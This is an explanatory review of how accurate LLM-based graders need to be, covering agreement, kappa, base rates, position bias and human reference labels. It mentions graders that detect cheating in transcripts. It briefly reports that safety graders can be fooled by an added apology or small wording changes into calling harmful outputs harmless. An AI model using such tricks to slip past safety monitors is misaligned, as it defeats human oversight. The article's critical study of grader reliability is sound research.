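# How reliable an automated model-based grader must be for a given evaluation purpose

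## Model-based graders and how their errors are counted

A model-based grader is an AI model that marks an AI system's outputs on a set of evaluation tasks. When the outputs are free text, a grader, usually a large language model (LLM), often marks them in place of a person. Practitioners also call such a grader an autograder or an LLM judge. The grader's mistakes carry over into any conclusion based on its marks, such as a benchmark percentage or an assurance that some dangerous behaviour is rare. Anyone who relies on the marks therefore needs to know how accurate the grader is and how accurate it needs to be.

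The simplest way to mark an answer automatically is to check whether it exactly matches a stored one. This works for numbers and multiple choice but is unreliable for phrases and sentences. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on Australian clinical rules and deliberately used exact matching with no model grader. Epstein reviewed the failures by hand and found that the scorer had rejected "the entire limb" because the key read "entire_limb". Ignoring differences in case, dashes and similar details corrected only 25 of 107 suspect failures, and most of the others were paraphrases. Epstein then turned the affected questions into choices from a list. After the main round of changes, every model's score rose, by between 0.3 and 4.8 points, though part of the rise may be because recognising an answer is easier than producing one.

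Exact matching can miss far more than that. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), only 760 of 3,800 answer slots had a word-for-word match to the key from any model, so exact matching could have marked at most about 20% of any model's answers correct. Physicians marked 66% of the best model's answers correct.

People can judge what an answer means however it is worded, but they are slow and expensive, especially experts. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, calls expert graders both the gold standard and one of the main bottlenecks in evaluation. In several of its comparisons, a model working from a single written rubric matched or beat nonexpert human graders using less than a thousandth of the time and money, although the human grading was a small pilot.

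Model-based grading is recent. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, cite an instance from 2021, but the usual reference is a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), that paper showed that strong graders reached over 80% agreement with human preferences on general chat tasks. *Autorubric* (2026), which presents a software framework for model-based grading, describes it as the default approach for evaluating generated text at scale.

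### Forms of grader

The simplest model-based grader receives the question, a reference answer (the key) and the system's answer, and returns right or wrong. In the standard case, given in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the key reads "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and the model has written "the FBI". *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found this kind of grading significantly more accurate than multiple-choice testing, and more accurate than a grader with no reference answer. But *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that a grader relying on the key alone inherits any gaps in it, while a grader without a key tends to credit wrong answers.

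Where no single answer is right, the grader can mark against a rubric, for example by giving an essay a mark from 1 to 5. *Best Practice* (2026) defines a rubric as a set of scoring levels, developed with domain experts, each with explicit criteria that a response must meet. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union.

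A pairwise grader compares two answers and picks the better one. This gives a win rate, which is of little use when no second answer exists or when the evaluator wants to know how good an answer is in itself. Pairwise and pass/fail grading can also give very different results. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) used both on answers to real questions about South Korean fire-safety law, with the National Fire Agency's official replies as the reference. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was given the relevant statutes, the grader passed 59.0% of its answers against the official replies but preferred its answer to the official one in only 17.5% of pairwise comparisons.

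In the last form, the grader reports whether a behaviour occurred in a transcript, such as the system cheating on the test or remarking that it was being evaluated. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a transcript as the complete record of an attempt at a task, including tool calls and reasoning. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check these graders against human labels on a representative sample, as it does for graders that score answers.

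### The two-by-two table

Checking a grader means having people mark some of the same outputs. Their verdict on each output is the reference label, and the outputs that carry both verdicts make up the labelled sample. (How far people agree with one another, and so how much a reference label is worth, is a separate problem.) When both verdicts are yes or no, every output falls into one of four cells. Chae and colleagues published such a table for GPT-4o's answers on fire-safety law, with GPT-4o also as the grader and two of the researchers supplying the human ratings:

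| | Reference label: correct | Reference label: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader: pass** | 61.2% (rightly passed) | 0.9% (wrongly passed) | 62.1% |
| **Grader: fail** | 10.8% (wrongly failed) | 27.1% (rightly failed) | 37.9% |
| **Total** | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The measures that the literature uses all come out of these cells.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of outputs with the feature in question, here being correct, that the grader marks as having it: 61.2 / 72.0, or 85%.
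- **Specificity** is the share of outputs without the feature that the grader marks as lacking it: 27.1 / 28.0, or 97%. Had the feature been "incorrect", as it might be in a search for failures, the two figures would change places.
- The **base rate** is the share of all outputs that truly have the feature, here 72.0%.
- The **raw score** is the share that the grader marks as having it, 62.1%.
- The **true score** is the share that reference labels would give if every output were labelled correctly. Taking the human ratings as correct, it is 72.0%, the same number as the base rate. "True score" names it as the thing an evaluator wants to learn, "base rate" as a condition under which the grader works.
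- **Precision** is the share of the grader's flags that are right. For passes it is 61.2 / 62.1, or 99%. For failures it is 27.1 / 37.9, or 72%, so more than a quarter of the answers that the grader rejected were acceptable.
- **Agreement** is the share of outputs on which grader and reference label coincide: 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3%.

Chae and colleagues call an agreement of 88.3% high, but an evaluator who reported the raw score would understate the system's performance by 9.9 points. Disagreement is the sum of the wrong passes and the wrong failures, 0.9 + 10.8 = 11.7%, while the error in the score is their difference, 0.9 − 10.8 = −9.9 points. If the same 11.7% had been split evenly between wrong passes and wrong failures, agreement would still be 88.3% and the raw score would be exactly right. Agreement therefore determines only the maximum size of the error in the score, which equals the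 disagreement rate.

Part of any agreement is luck. A grader that passed every fire-safety answer unread would agree with the reference label 72% of the time. **Cohen's kappa** allows for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement to be expected if grader and people had kept their overall pass rates but handed out their verdicts independently:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

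For the fire-safety answers, chance agreement is the probability that both pass an answer plus the probability that both fail it: 0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280 = 0.553. Kappa is then (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or about 0.74. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is chance level, which is what the grader that passes everything gets.

How far kappa falls below agreement depends on how lopsided the verdicts are. In *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026), one grader marked 20 human-labelled solutions to clashes between versions of a program. It passed 15 of the 16 good solutions and failed two of the four bad ones. Agreement is 85%, but with so few bad solutions chance agreement is already 71%, so kappa is only 0.48. In a much larger test, of 21 graders, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) also found that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48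 on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. On RewardBench, another benchmark in that study, the average gap between the two measures was only 10 points. Thakur and colleagues dropped kappa from a later version of their paper, citing documented theoretical problems, and used a close relative, Scott's pi, instead. Even the graders that did best on Scott's pi gave scores up to 5 points away from the human ones.

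Neither kappa nor agreement shows the 9.9-point gap, because each reduces four cells to one number that doesn't show the direction of the errors. If a report prints the whole table, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

It should also state how many outputs the table is based on. Chae and colleagues give only percentages, not the number of answers the two raters marked. The raters probably worked on a subset, because the 62.1% pass rate matches none of the three reported for GPT-4o on the whole benchmark (24.5%, 44.0% and 59.0%, depending on what the model could consult). The missing count matters most for the smallest cell, the incorrect answers that the grader passed. If the sample had been 200 answers, about 56 would have been incorrect and the grader would have passed two of them, which is compatible with a specificity between roughly 88% and 99%.

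### Random and systematic error

Mistakes distort an average less when they cancel out. Random errors, as the term is used here, go in both directions equally often, so over many outputs the wrong passes offset the wrong failures. Systematic errors go mostly in one direction, and grading more outputs does not remove their effect. If the fire-safety grader kept the error rates in its table, its score would be 9.9 points too low on average, however many answers it graded. The standard deviation of that shortfall would be about 3.3 points over 100 answers and about 0.3 over 10,000.

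The lean in that table comes from how the grader used the official reply. Chae and colleagues found that it treated the reply as an absolute standard and tended to fail answers that were more specific. One question asked whether any part of an open-air vehicle ramp can go without fire detectors. The official reply named one exemption that might apply and advised consulting the local fire station. GPT-4o listed all the exemptions in the technical standard. The human raters accepted this answer, but the grader did not.

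*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), which describes a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy, contains both kinds of error. People and a GPT-5.4 grader scored the chatbot's answers from 0 to 2. On groundedness, meaning whether an answer rests on the documents the chatbot retrieved, the grader averaged 1.667 and people averaged 1.632, although a kappa of 0.400 implies that they often disagreed about individual answers. On correctness, the grader averaged 1.442 and people averaged 1.240, a difference of about a tenth of the scale. Using the grader would therefore have made little difference to someone who needed only the average groundedness score, but its average correctness score was too high, and adding more questions to the test would not have fixed that.

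Random errors in yes-or-no grading can systematically bias a score, even when the grader is equally likely to misjudge right and wrong answers. Suppose a grader reverses one verdict in ten at random and the system's true score is 72%. The grader will wrongly fail 7.2% of the outputs and wrongly pass 2.8%, because there are more right answers to misjudge, so the raw score will be 67.6%. The two kinds of error cancel only when the true score is 50%.

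Other biases come from the graders themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* lists several that studies have suggested, including giving higher marks to outputs from models in the grader's own family and preferring longer answers. However, GPT-4o graded its own answers on fire-safety law more strictly than human raters did, so an evaluator has to measure the direction of a grader's bias rather than infer it from a general tendency.

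A grader can have lower agreement and kappa than the fire-safety grader and still distort the results less. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports a check of individual fields, such as author and year, in bibliography entries written by AI models. A person re-marked 521 of the fields that a model grader had judged, using the same three labels, and agreed with the grader on 419 of them (80% agreement, kappa about 0.67). Replacing the grader's labels with the human ones changed the overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points, largely because string comparison had already settled 94.1% of all fields and the grader judged only the rest. The order of the models stayed the same even when the researchers left out every field that the grader had decided. The fire-safety grader, by contrast, put its system's score almost ten points too low despite 88% agreement.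 Whether a grader is accurate enough therefore depends on the purpose of the evaluation as well as on the grader's accuracy.

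## Consistency, agreement, accuracy and validity

People who call a grader reliable can mean any of four things:

- **Consistency** is how far a grader gives the same verdict when an evaluator repeats, rewords or reorders its task. Psychometrics, the study of mental tests, reserves the word "reliability" for this.
- **Agreement** is how often the grader matches the reference label, or another grader.
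- **Accuracy** is the share of the grader's verdicts that are right. It equals agreement if the reference labels contain no mistakes.
- **Validity** is how well evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score.

A grader can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A grader that passes every answer is perfectly consistent, but its specificity is zero and its marks are useless. Accuracy can also exceed consistency. If a grader judges 90% of answers correctly and makes its mistakes at random, independently on each run, two runs will give the same yes-or-no verdict on only 82% of the answers on average (0.9² + 0.1²).

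A grader can also be consistent without agreeing with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small models each scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters and were 23 points too high on average. The raters' own scores correlated at 0.967 with one another, so disagreement among people cannot explain the gap. Both models were old and weak, so the result does not show how often current graders are consistent but disagree with people. Correlation is also a weaker test than agreement, because adding 20 points to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 graders and found that a high correlation with people did not guarantee good agreement.

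Two graders can agree with each other more than either agrees with people. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect the norms of research integrity, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same verdict on 96.3% of 20,548 responses. On a separate human-marked sample of 1,000, they matched the human consensus on only 90.8% and 91.5% of the responses they could judge. The samples differ, but the most likely explanation is that the graders share some mistakes. Agreement with reference labels can also understate accuracy. If a tenth of the labels were wrong, a perfect grader would agree with only 90% of them.

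Even a faultless grader does not guarantee validity. Suppose a grader checks whether a chatbot's replies contain a refusal, and is always right. It is consistent and agrees with any correct labels, but the refusal rate would still be poor evidence that the replies are harmless, because a reply can open with a refusal and then give dangerous instructions. Conversely, a grader with low agreement can support a valid conclusion about an average, as with the groundedness scores in *Unjamming Deferrals*.

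### How the test set affects agreement and kappa

Agreement and kappa describe a grader and a test set together. Take a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If b is the base rate, here the share of answers that are correct, then:

agreement = 0.9b + 0.7(1 − b)

If a grader passes 90% of correct answers and fails 70% of incorrect ones, its agreement when half the answers are correct is 0.45 + 0.35 = 80%. It passes 60% of the answers, 45% rightly and 15% wrongly, so chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. When 90% of the answers are correct, agreement rises to 0.81 + 0.07 = 88%. But the grader now passes 84% of the answers, so chance agreement rises to 0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.1 = 0.772, and kappa falls to 0.108 / 0.228, or about 0.47.

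| Base rate | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 61.2% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 80% | 50.0% | 0.60 |
| 90% | 88% | 77.2% | 0.47 |

The grader is the same in every row. An evaluator who required a kappa of 0.6 would accept it only on the second test set, and one who required 85% agreement would accept it only on the third.

This can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong grader. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two graders on 1,000 outputs, of which 83 were violations. The first caught 63 violations and wrongly flagged 133 other outputs. The second caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. The second has higher agreement, 90% against 85%, although it missed almost twice as many violations. A grader that flagged nothing would have had higher agreement than either, at 91.7%. The paper recommends balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and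 specificity, which is 0.81 for the first grader and 0.75 for the second. For the grader in the table above, balanced accuracy is 0.80 at every base rate.

A grader's sensitivity and specificity stay fixed only while the kinds of correct and wrong answers it grades stay similar. If the wrong answers become more convincing, specificity is likely to fall whatever the base rate. An evaluator who applies these figures from one test set to another assumes that both are equally hard to grade.

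### Repeatability and position bias

*Reliability without Validity* is the largest test of these differences. It ran 21 graders from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. The graders compared pairs of answers from three sources: 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, which records human preferences; 350 from JudgeBench, which records objective correctness; and 2,981 from RewardBench, which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one.

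A grader's rank depended heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench but 19th or 20th on JudgeBench (the paper gives both positions). Part of that drop is because all 21 graders had kappas between 0.376 and 0.511 on MT-Bench, so small differences decided the order. On JudgeBench, kappas ranged from 0.271 to 0.875, and Llama's fell from 0.465 to 0.283.

On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every grader. The paper attributes this gap to chance agreement, but chance cannot account for all of it. If the three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78 rather than the reported 0.48. The agreement figure excludes comparisons that people called a tie, whereas kappa apparently includes them, so the two numbers seem to describe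 different sets of items. On RewardBench, which has only two possible labels, chance agreement explains most of the gap. The best grader agreed with 95.6% of the labels, which implies a kappa of about 0.91 if the labels are evenly split, and the reported kappa is 0.898.

The audit also compared repeatability with **position bias**, a grader's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The researchers repeated each comparison three to five times and showed every pair in both orders. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability of any grader on MT-Bench, 0.992 out of a possible 1. Yet reversing the order of the answers changed its verdict on 18.9% of the MT-Bench pairs and 36.7% of the JudgeBench pairs. When a verdict changes with the order, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong, however often the grader repeats both. High repeatability is unsurprising here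 because the researchers ran all graders at temperature 0, which makes a model choose the most likely next word.

The paper measures position bias as the distance between one half and the share of comparisons that the first answer wins. Qwen 3 8B had the largest of the 21 figures, 0.192, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.002. These figures are harder to interpret than the rate at which verdicts change when the answers are swapped. If every comparison had a winner, the bias could be at most half that rate, so ties or some difference in counting probably affect Qwen's figure. The bias can also be low when many verdicts change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. MiniMax M2.7's bias was only 0.020, but its verdict changed with the order on 18.1% of MT-Bench pairs.

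Position bias also affects large, recent models. GPT-5.4 changed its verdict on 11.4% of MT-Bench pairs when the two answers swapped places. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 3.8%, and on only 2.2% of the harder JudgeBench pairs. The researchers turned off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning, so they might do better with full reasoning.

### What one grader's marks show without labels

Because labels are expensive, some evaluators borrow statistics from educational testing that can be calculated from the grader's marks alone. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested whether such statistics measure the grader at all. The study used 210 short answers to 15 science questions, and each question had a checklist of ten elements. Zhu assembled every answer from sentences that did or did not state an element, and so knew the right verdict on each element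 without human raters. In place of many of the missing elements, Zhu put a sentence on the same topic that made a different claim.

The grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, returned ten clear verdicts each for 180 of the answers, and 4.72% of those verdicts were wrong. Nearly all the errors were lenient. The grader accepted 10.4% of the elements that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. In one answer about refrigerators, it gave credit for an expansion valve that the answer never mentioned.

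Zhu then calculated KR-20, a standard coefficient of internal consistency. It measures how far the elements of a checklist go together, so that an answer with one element tends to have the others:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) / s²)

K is the number of elements, p is the share of answers marked as having a given element, and s² is the variance of the total scores. If the elements were unrelated, s² would equal the sum of the p(1 − p) terms and the coefficient would be zero.

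KR-20 was 0.5223 on the grader's verdicts and 0.5231 on the error-free ones, so anyone who took 0.52 as the grader's reliability would have rated a perfect grader the same. The two values are this close partly by luck. Independent errors at the same rates would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but this grader's errors clustered within answers and questions, which raised it again.

In Zhu's simulations, KR-20 depended heavily on how much the answers in the test set differed in quality. When only this variation changed and the error rate stayed at 4.72%, KR-20 rose from 0.01, when all answers were equally likely to contain an element, to 0.68, when they differed widely. A grader with a 10% error rate had a KR-20 of 0.451, and one with twice that error rate had a KR-20 of 0.457 on a more varied set of answers.

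KR-20 cannot isolate the grader's contribution because one grader under one prompt produced every verdict, leaving no variation between graders to measure. The statistic divides the variation in the verdicts among the answers, the checklist elements and a remainder, and the grader's errors end up in these three parts. Leniency towards a whole answer makes that answer look better than it is, leniency on one element across all answers makes that element look easier, and isolated errors go into the remainder. To separate the grader's contribution, an evaluator must either know the right verdicts or vary the grader, for instance by rewording its instructions.

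Two other borrowed statistics had the same problem. With a pass mark of five elements, the grader made the right pass-or-fail decision on 92.8% of the answers. The dependability index, which is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark although it looks like an accuracy, was 0.600. Livingston–Lewis accuracy, which treats the checklist as a sample from a longer one, was 0.812. Both statistics were lower on the error-free verdicts, where every decision is right, at 0.543 and 0.781.

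Zhu sets out which questions each kind of evidence can answer:

| Question | What answers it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the grader's pass or fail right? | Accuracy | Reference labels |
| Where does the grader err, and in which direction? | Rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection for each checklist line | Reference labels |
| Do its decisions depend on how the instructions are worded? | Variation across rewordings | Several wordings |
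| Do the checklist elements rank answers consistently? | KR-20 | Neither |
| Would a pass survive another sample of elements? | Livingston–Lewis statistics | Neither |

Rerunning the same prompt doesn't show whether the scores would change if the prompt were reworded. In a pilot on 20 answers, two runs gave identical scores, which would produce a perfect reliability coefficient even if the scores were wrong.

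The study covers one grader and an artificial task close to spotting sentences, so its error rate is weak evidence about other graders. The error rate also excludes the 30 answers that did not receive ten clear verdicts, and counting every verdict on those answers as wrong would raise it to 18.3%. The argument about variation does not depend on either error rate.

**Item response theory**, another method from educational testing, does vary the grader's instructions. It treats each score as the joint result of an answer's hidden quality and the properties of the instrument that measured it. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, applied it to seven graders, whose prompts they altered with typing errors, line breaks or synonyms. In their model, the probability that an answer receives a score of at least k is:

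P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

Here θ is the quality of the answer, which is the same for every version of the prompt. Each version has its own α, which measures how sharply it separates good answers from bad, and its own thresholds β_k, which set how good an answer must be to reach each score.

Choi and colleagues first check whether a grader is stable under these changes, and compare it with people only if it is. No grader passed on every criterion. They also calculate "marginal reliability", the share of variation in the estimated qualities that is not estimation error, and treat a value below 0.7 as a sign that a model is unfit to be a grader. Zhu objects that this figure, like KR-20, depends on how much the answers differ. One of the study's results supports the objection. All seven graders scored between 0.34 and 0.53 on the understandability of chatbot replies, which suggests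 a problem with the replies or the two-point scale rather than with every grader. A grader can also have a high value without agreeing with people. On image grading, the graders reached 0.80 to 0.96, but their correlations with human ratings were near zero.

Adding human scores makes it possible to measure the direction of a grader's errors. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a regression that predicts each score from the grader, the system that wrote the answer and the question. A separate term for each combination of grader and system shows whether a grader favours particular systems. Terms for grader and question help distinguish random disagreement from consistent bias, and the method gives a margin of uncertainty for each effect. The paper demonstrates the method on simulated data, so it shows what the method can detect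 but not how biased real graders are.

### The measurement critique

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers adopted model-based graders before examining their validity. Following measurement theory, it distinguishes random error, which lowers reliability, from systematic error, which lowers validity. It also divides validity into seven parts: whether scores look plausible, cover the whole concept, correlate with other measures of it, avoid picking up different concepts, predict related outcomes, fit known hypotheses, and have acceptable consequences when used.

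Most evidence supporting automated graders concerns only their correlation with human scores. That evidence is weak if the human scores are poor, or if the grader and the human raters were given different tasks. Chehbouni and colleagues describe the second problem in studies that used SummEval, a benchmark of summaries. Its human raters judged fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Later studies that compared graders with those ratings used scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, or had the grader choose between two summaries, and they defined fluency differently or not at all. A correlation between such scores does not show that both measure fluency.

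The critique also questions whether graders measure only what they are supposed to. It cites evidence that graders confuse fluency with relevance, and that adding an apology to unsafe text can lead a safety grader to call it harmless. It also cites a study in which small changes in wording led a safety grader to misclassify up to 100% of harmful outputs. These are worst cases under deliberate manipulation, so they do not show the error rate on ordinary outputs. The paper acknowledges that its literature review is selective, so it establishes that these failures occur but not that they are typical. It also challenges the assumptions that graders are capable, scalable and cheap. It accepts that graders usually cost less than people but argues that researchers overlook the effects on annotators' jobs and the environment.

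The line between reliability and validity depends on what counts as repeating a measurement. For example, Chehbouni and colleagues treat position bias as a failure of reliability, because a small change to the prompt alters the verdict. *Reliability without Validity* treats it as a failure of validity, because the grader gives the same biased verdict whenever the order stays the same. An evaluator who claims that a grader is consistent therefore needs to state which changes they tried.

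### What consistency checks are good for

Disagreement between two graders can prove, without any labels, that at least one of them makes errors. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that when two graders disagree about an answer, they cannot both be right. If they disagree on a share d of the outputs, their error rates must add up to at least d, so at least one of them is wrong on d/2 or more. The true error rate can be much higher than this bound. The two graders in *SciIntBench* disagreed on 3.7% of responses, which proves only that at least one of them was wrong on 1.85% or more, but each differed from the human consensus about 9% of the time.

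*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a grader's verdicts contradict one another. For each of 650 questions, a grader compares six answers in pairs, in both orders, which gives 30 verdicts. The paper then counts the fewest verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. If the answers have a true ranking, the grader made at least that many errors. When one model had written all six answers, so that they were similar in quality, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts needed an average of 4.1 changes, so at least 14% of them were wrong. Gemini was the most consistent of the 13 graders, yet reversing the order changed its verdict on a quarter of these pairs.

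The measures also predicted which graders made more errors on labelled tests, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.89. The 13 graders ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so general ability may explain much of the correlation, which may be weaker among graders of similar strength. Still, Feng and colleagues estimate that a full check costs less than $7, against about $82,000 for people to make the same comparisons. An evaluator can use the check to reject a bad grader before paying for labels.

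Passing a consistency check is much weaker evidence about a grader's accuracy than failing one. A grader that always chose the longer answer would give the same verdict in either order, and its choices would rank the answers consistently by length, so the check would find no errors. Adding a second grader with the same preference would not help, since the two would never disagree. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) points out that logical consistency can never reveal that graders who agree are wrong.

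## Human judgment as the standard a grader is checked against

The reference labels used to measure a grader's accuracy usually come from people, who make mistakes and disagree with one another. The measured accuracy therefore depends on who supplied the labels and how they settled their disagreements.

### Kinds of reference label

The cheapest reference label is one expert's verdict, which reflects that expert's slips and personal standards. If several people mark the same output, the evaluator can use the majority verdict or the average mark. This removes many individual slips but keeps any mistake that most of the markers make. An adjudicated label is one that the markers or another expert settled after a disagreement. An answer key sets the accepted answer in advance, and an error in it counts against every system that answers that question correctly.

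The RAND study by Dev and colleagues used several kinds of human label across four benchmarks. One of three biologists marked each log of an AI agent trying to order DNA from a supplier. For written answers about biology techniques, the researchers averaged the marks of three biologists, and for school essays they used the combined marks of two or three experts. For replies to harmful requests, three people each judged whether the model had complied, and the researchers added up the verdicts into a score from 0 to 3. A score of 2 could mean either partial compliance or full compliance that one person missed.

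The study measured a grader's error as the average distance between its mark and the expert mark, as a percentage of the scale. With a single written rubric, GPT-4.1 had an error of 3.8% on the agent logs, 9.8% on harmful requests, 12.0% on biology answers and 13.4% on essays. Four more elaborate methods brought no consistent improvement, and some did much worse. On harmful requests, having a model rewrite the rubric raised GPT-4.1's error to 43.6%, and automatic prompt optimisation raised it to 46.9%. The study tested only models of the GPT-4.1 generation or older and excluded reasoning models.

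In the pilot with non-experts, three administrative assistants marked 47 essays, and three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology marked 48 biology answers. After allowing for differences between individual markers, Dev and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's error on the essays was 3 points lower than the non-experts' average of 16%. On the biology answers it was 1.5 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Outperforming laypeople is a weak test of a grader in a specialised field. The study did not measure how much experts' marks differed from each other, so its results cannot establish whether the grader could replace an expert.

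### Agreement between people

An evaluator can compare how often a grader agrees with people to how often people agree with each other. If two experts agree on 71% of verdicts, it is unreasonable to expect a grader to agree with each of them on 95%. *Can LLMs Grade Short-Answer Reading Comprehension Questions* (2023) states the common intuition that human agreement effectively limits a model's accuracy, but it also found that GPT-4 agreed with the reference labels more often than expert raters did when answers were sorted into three classes.

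A grader can agree with a person more often than two people agree with each other. Suppose two people each judge 85% of answers correctly, pass or fail, and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the answers. A perfect grader would agree with each person on 85%.

Several evaluations report both figures. *MKA* (2026) tests AI agents on professional tasks, using rubrics of factual checks such as computed values and required fields. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of real work tasks, experts in each occupation and an experimental grader both compare pieces of work. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) scores analyses of business cases. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), two people independently checked a grader's verdicts on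 125 requests.

In OpenAI's HealthBench, a grader judges whether replies in medical conversations meet written criteria. *MeditronFO* (2026) replaced OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, with the open model Gemma-4-31B and compared the new grader with physicians on OpenAI's test set of 29,511 judgments. It measured agreement by macro F1, the average of one score for "met" and one for "not met", each combining precision and sensitivity.

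| Evaluation | Measure | Between people | Grader and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MKA* | Same verdict on a criterion | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* | Same verdict on an answer | 85.8% | 86.6% and 87.9% |
| *GDPval* | Same preference | 71% | 66% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Scores within ten percentage points | 46.7% | 40% |
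| HealthBench, in *MeditronFO* | Macro F1 | 0.672 | 0.698 |
| *Judge's Verdict* | Kappa | 0.801 | 0.813 (best of 54 graders) |

The grader that falls furthest short of human agreement in relative terms may well be the most accurate in the table. The grader in *MKA* disagreed with a person on 3.8% of verdicts, 19 times as often as two people disagreed with each other, but it was marking objective criteria and was very likely right on most of them. The *GDPval* grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which experts agreed with each other, but both rates are much lower than those in *MKA*. If the experts were equally accurate, erred independently and always chose between two answers, each would be right about 82% of the time and the grader about 75%. These estimates also assume that one piece of work is really better, and where experts simply want different things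 there is no accuracy to estimate.

Matching people who often disagree with each other is therefore weak evidence that a grader is accurate. If two people agree on only 55% of pass-or-fail verdicts, the same calculation gives each an accuracy of 66%, and a grader that matched them would be wrong about a third of the time. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* correctly describes its grader's agreement with people as close to the level of agreement among people, but both levels are low. It concludes only that the grader's scores and the human scores tend to rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.54.

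A grader can also match people on individual verdicts and still shift the overall score. Gemma-4-31B did slightly better than physicians on the HealthBench test set. But when it graded OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, its score was 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's published score, which used GPT-4.1 as the grader, and 11.6 points higher on the hard questions. The gap varied by type of criterion, and the comparison with physicians covered only the consensus criteria, so this evidence does not show which grader is more accurate on the other types.

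In *Judge's Verdict*, three trained experts marked each of 1,994 answers against a reference answer. Four of the 54 graders agreed with them so closely that the paper calls these graders "super-consistent". The paper leaves open whether such graders find the right answer more reliably than individual people or ignore real differences of interpretation. The effect is small. The highest kappa was 0.813, compared with 0.801 between the experts, and the cut-off for super-consistency is based on how much agreement varied among only three pairs of experts. The leading grader, Mixtral 8x22B, was also one of the four models that wrote the answers. GPT-5-chat, a newer model, had a kappa of only 0.720, but kappa cannot show whether it marked worse or noticed mistakes that the experts missed.

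### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison with people into a pass-or-fail test of whether a grader can replace a human marker. It needs at least three people who have marked the same sample, ideally 50 to 100 outputs. The steps are:

1. Leave out one person, here called Anna, and use the other people's labels as the standard.
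2. For each output, calculate the share of the other people whose label the grader matches, and the share whose label Anna matches. For numerical scores, use the distance from the others' scores instead.
3. Calculate the share of outputs on which the grader does at least as well as Anna (ρ_f) and the share on which Anna does at least as well as the grader (ρ_h). Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether ρ_f is significantly greater than ρ_h − ε. The margin ε is a concession to the grader for being cheaper and faster. If the result is significant, the grader wins against Anna.
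5. Repeat this for every other person, with a correction for running several tests. The grader passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

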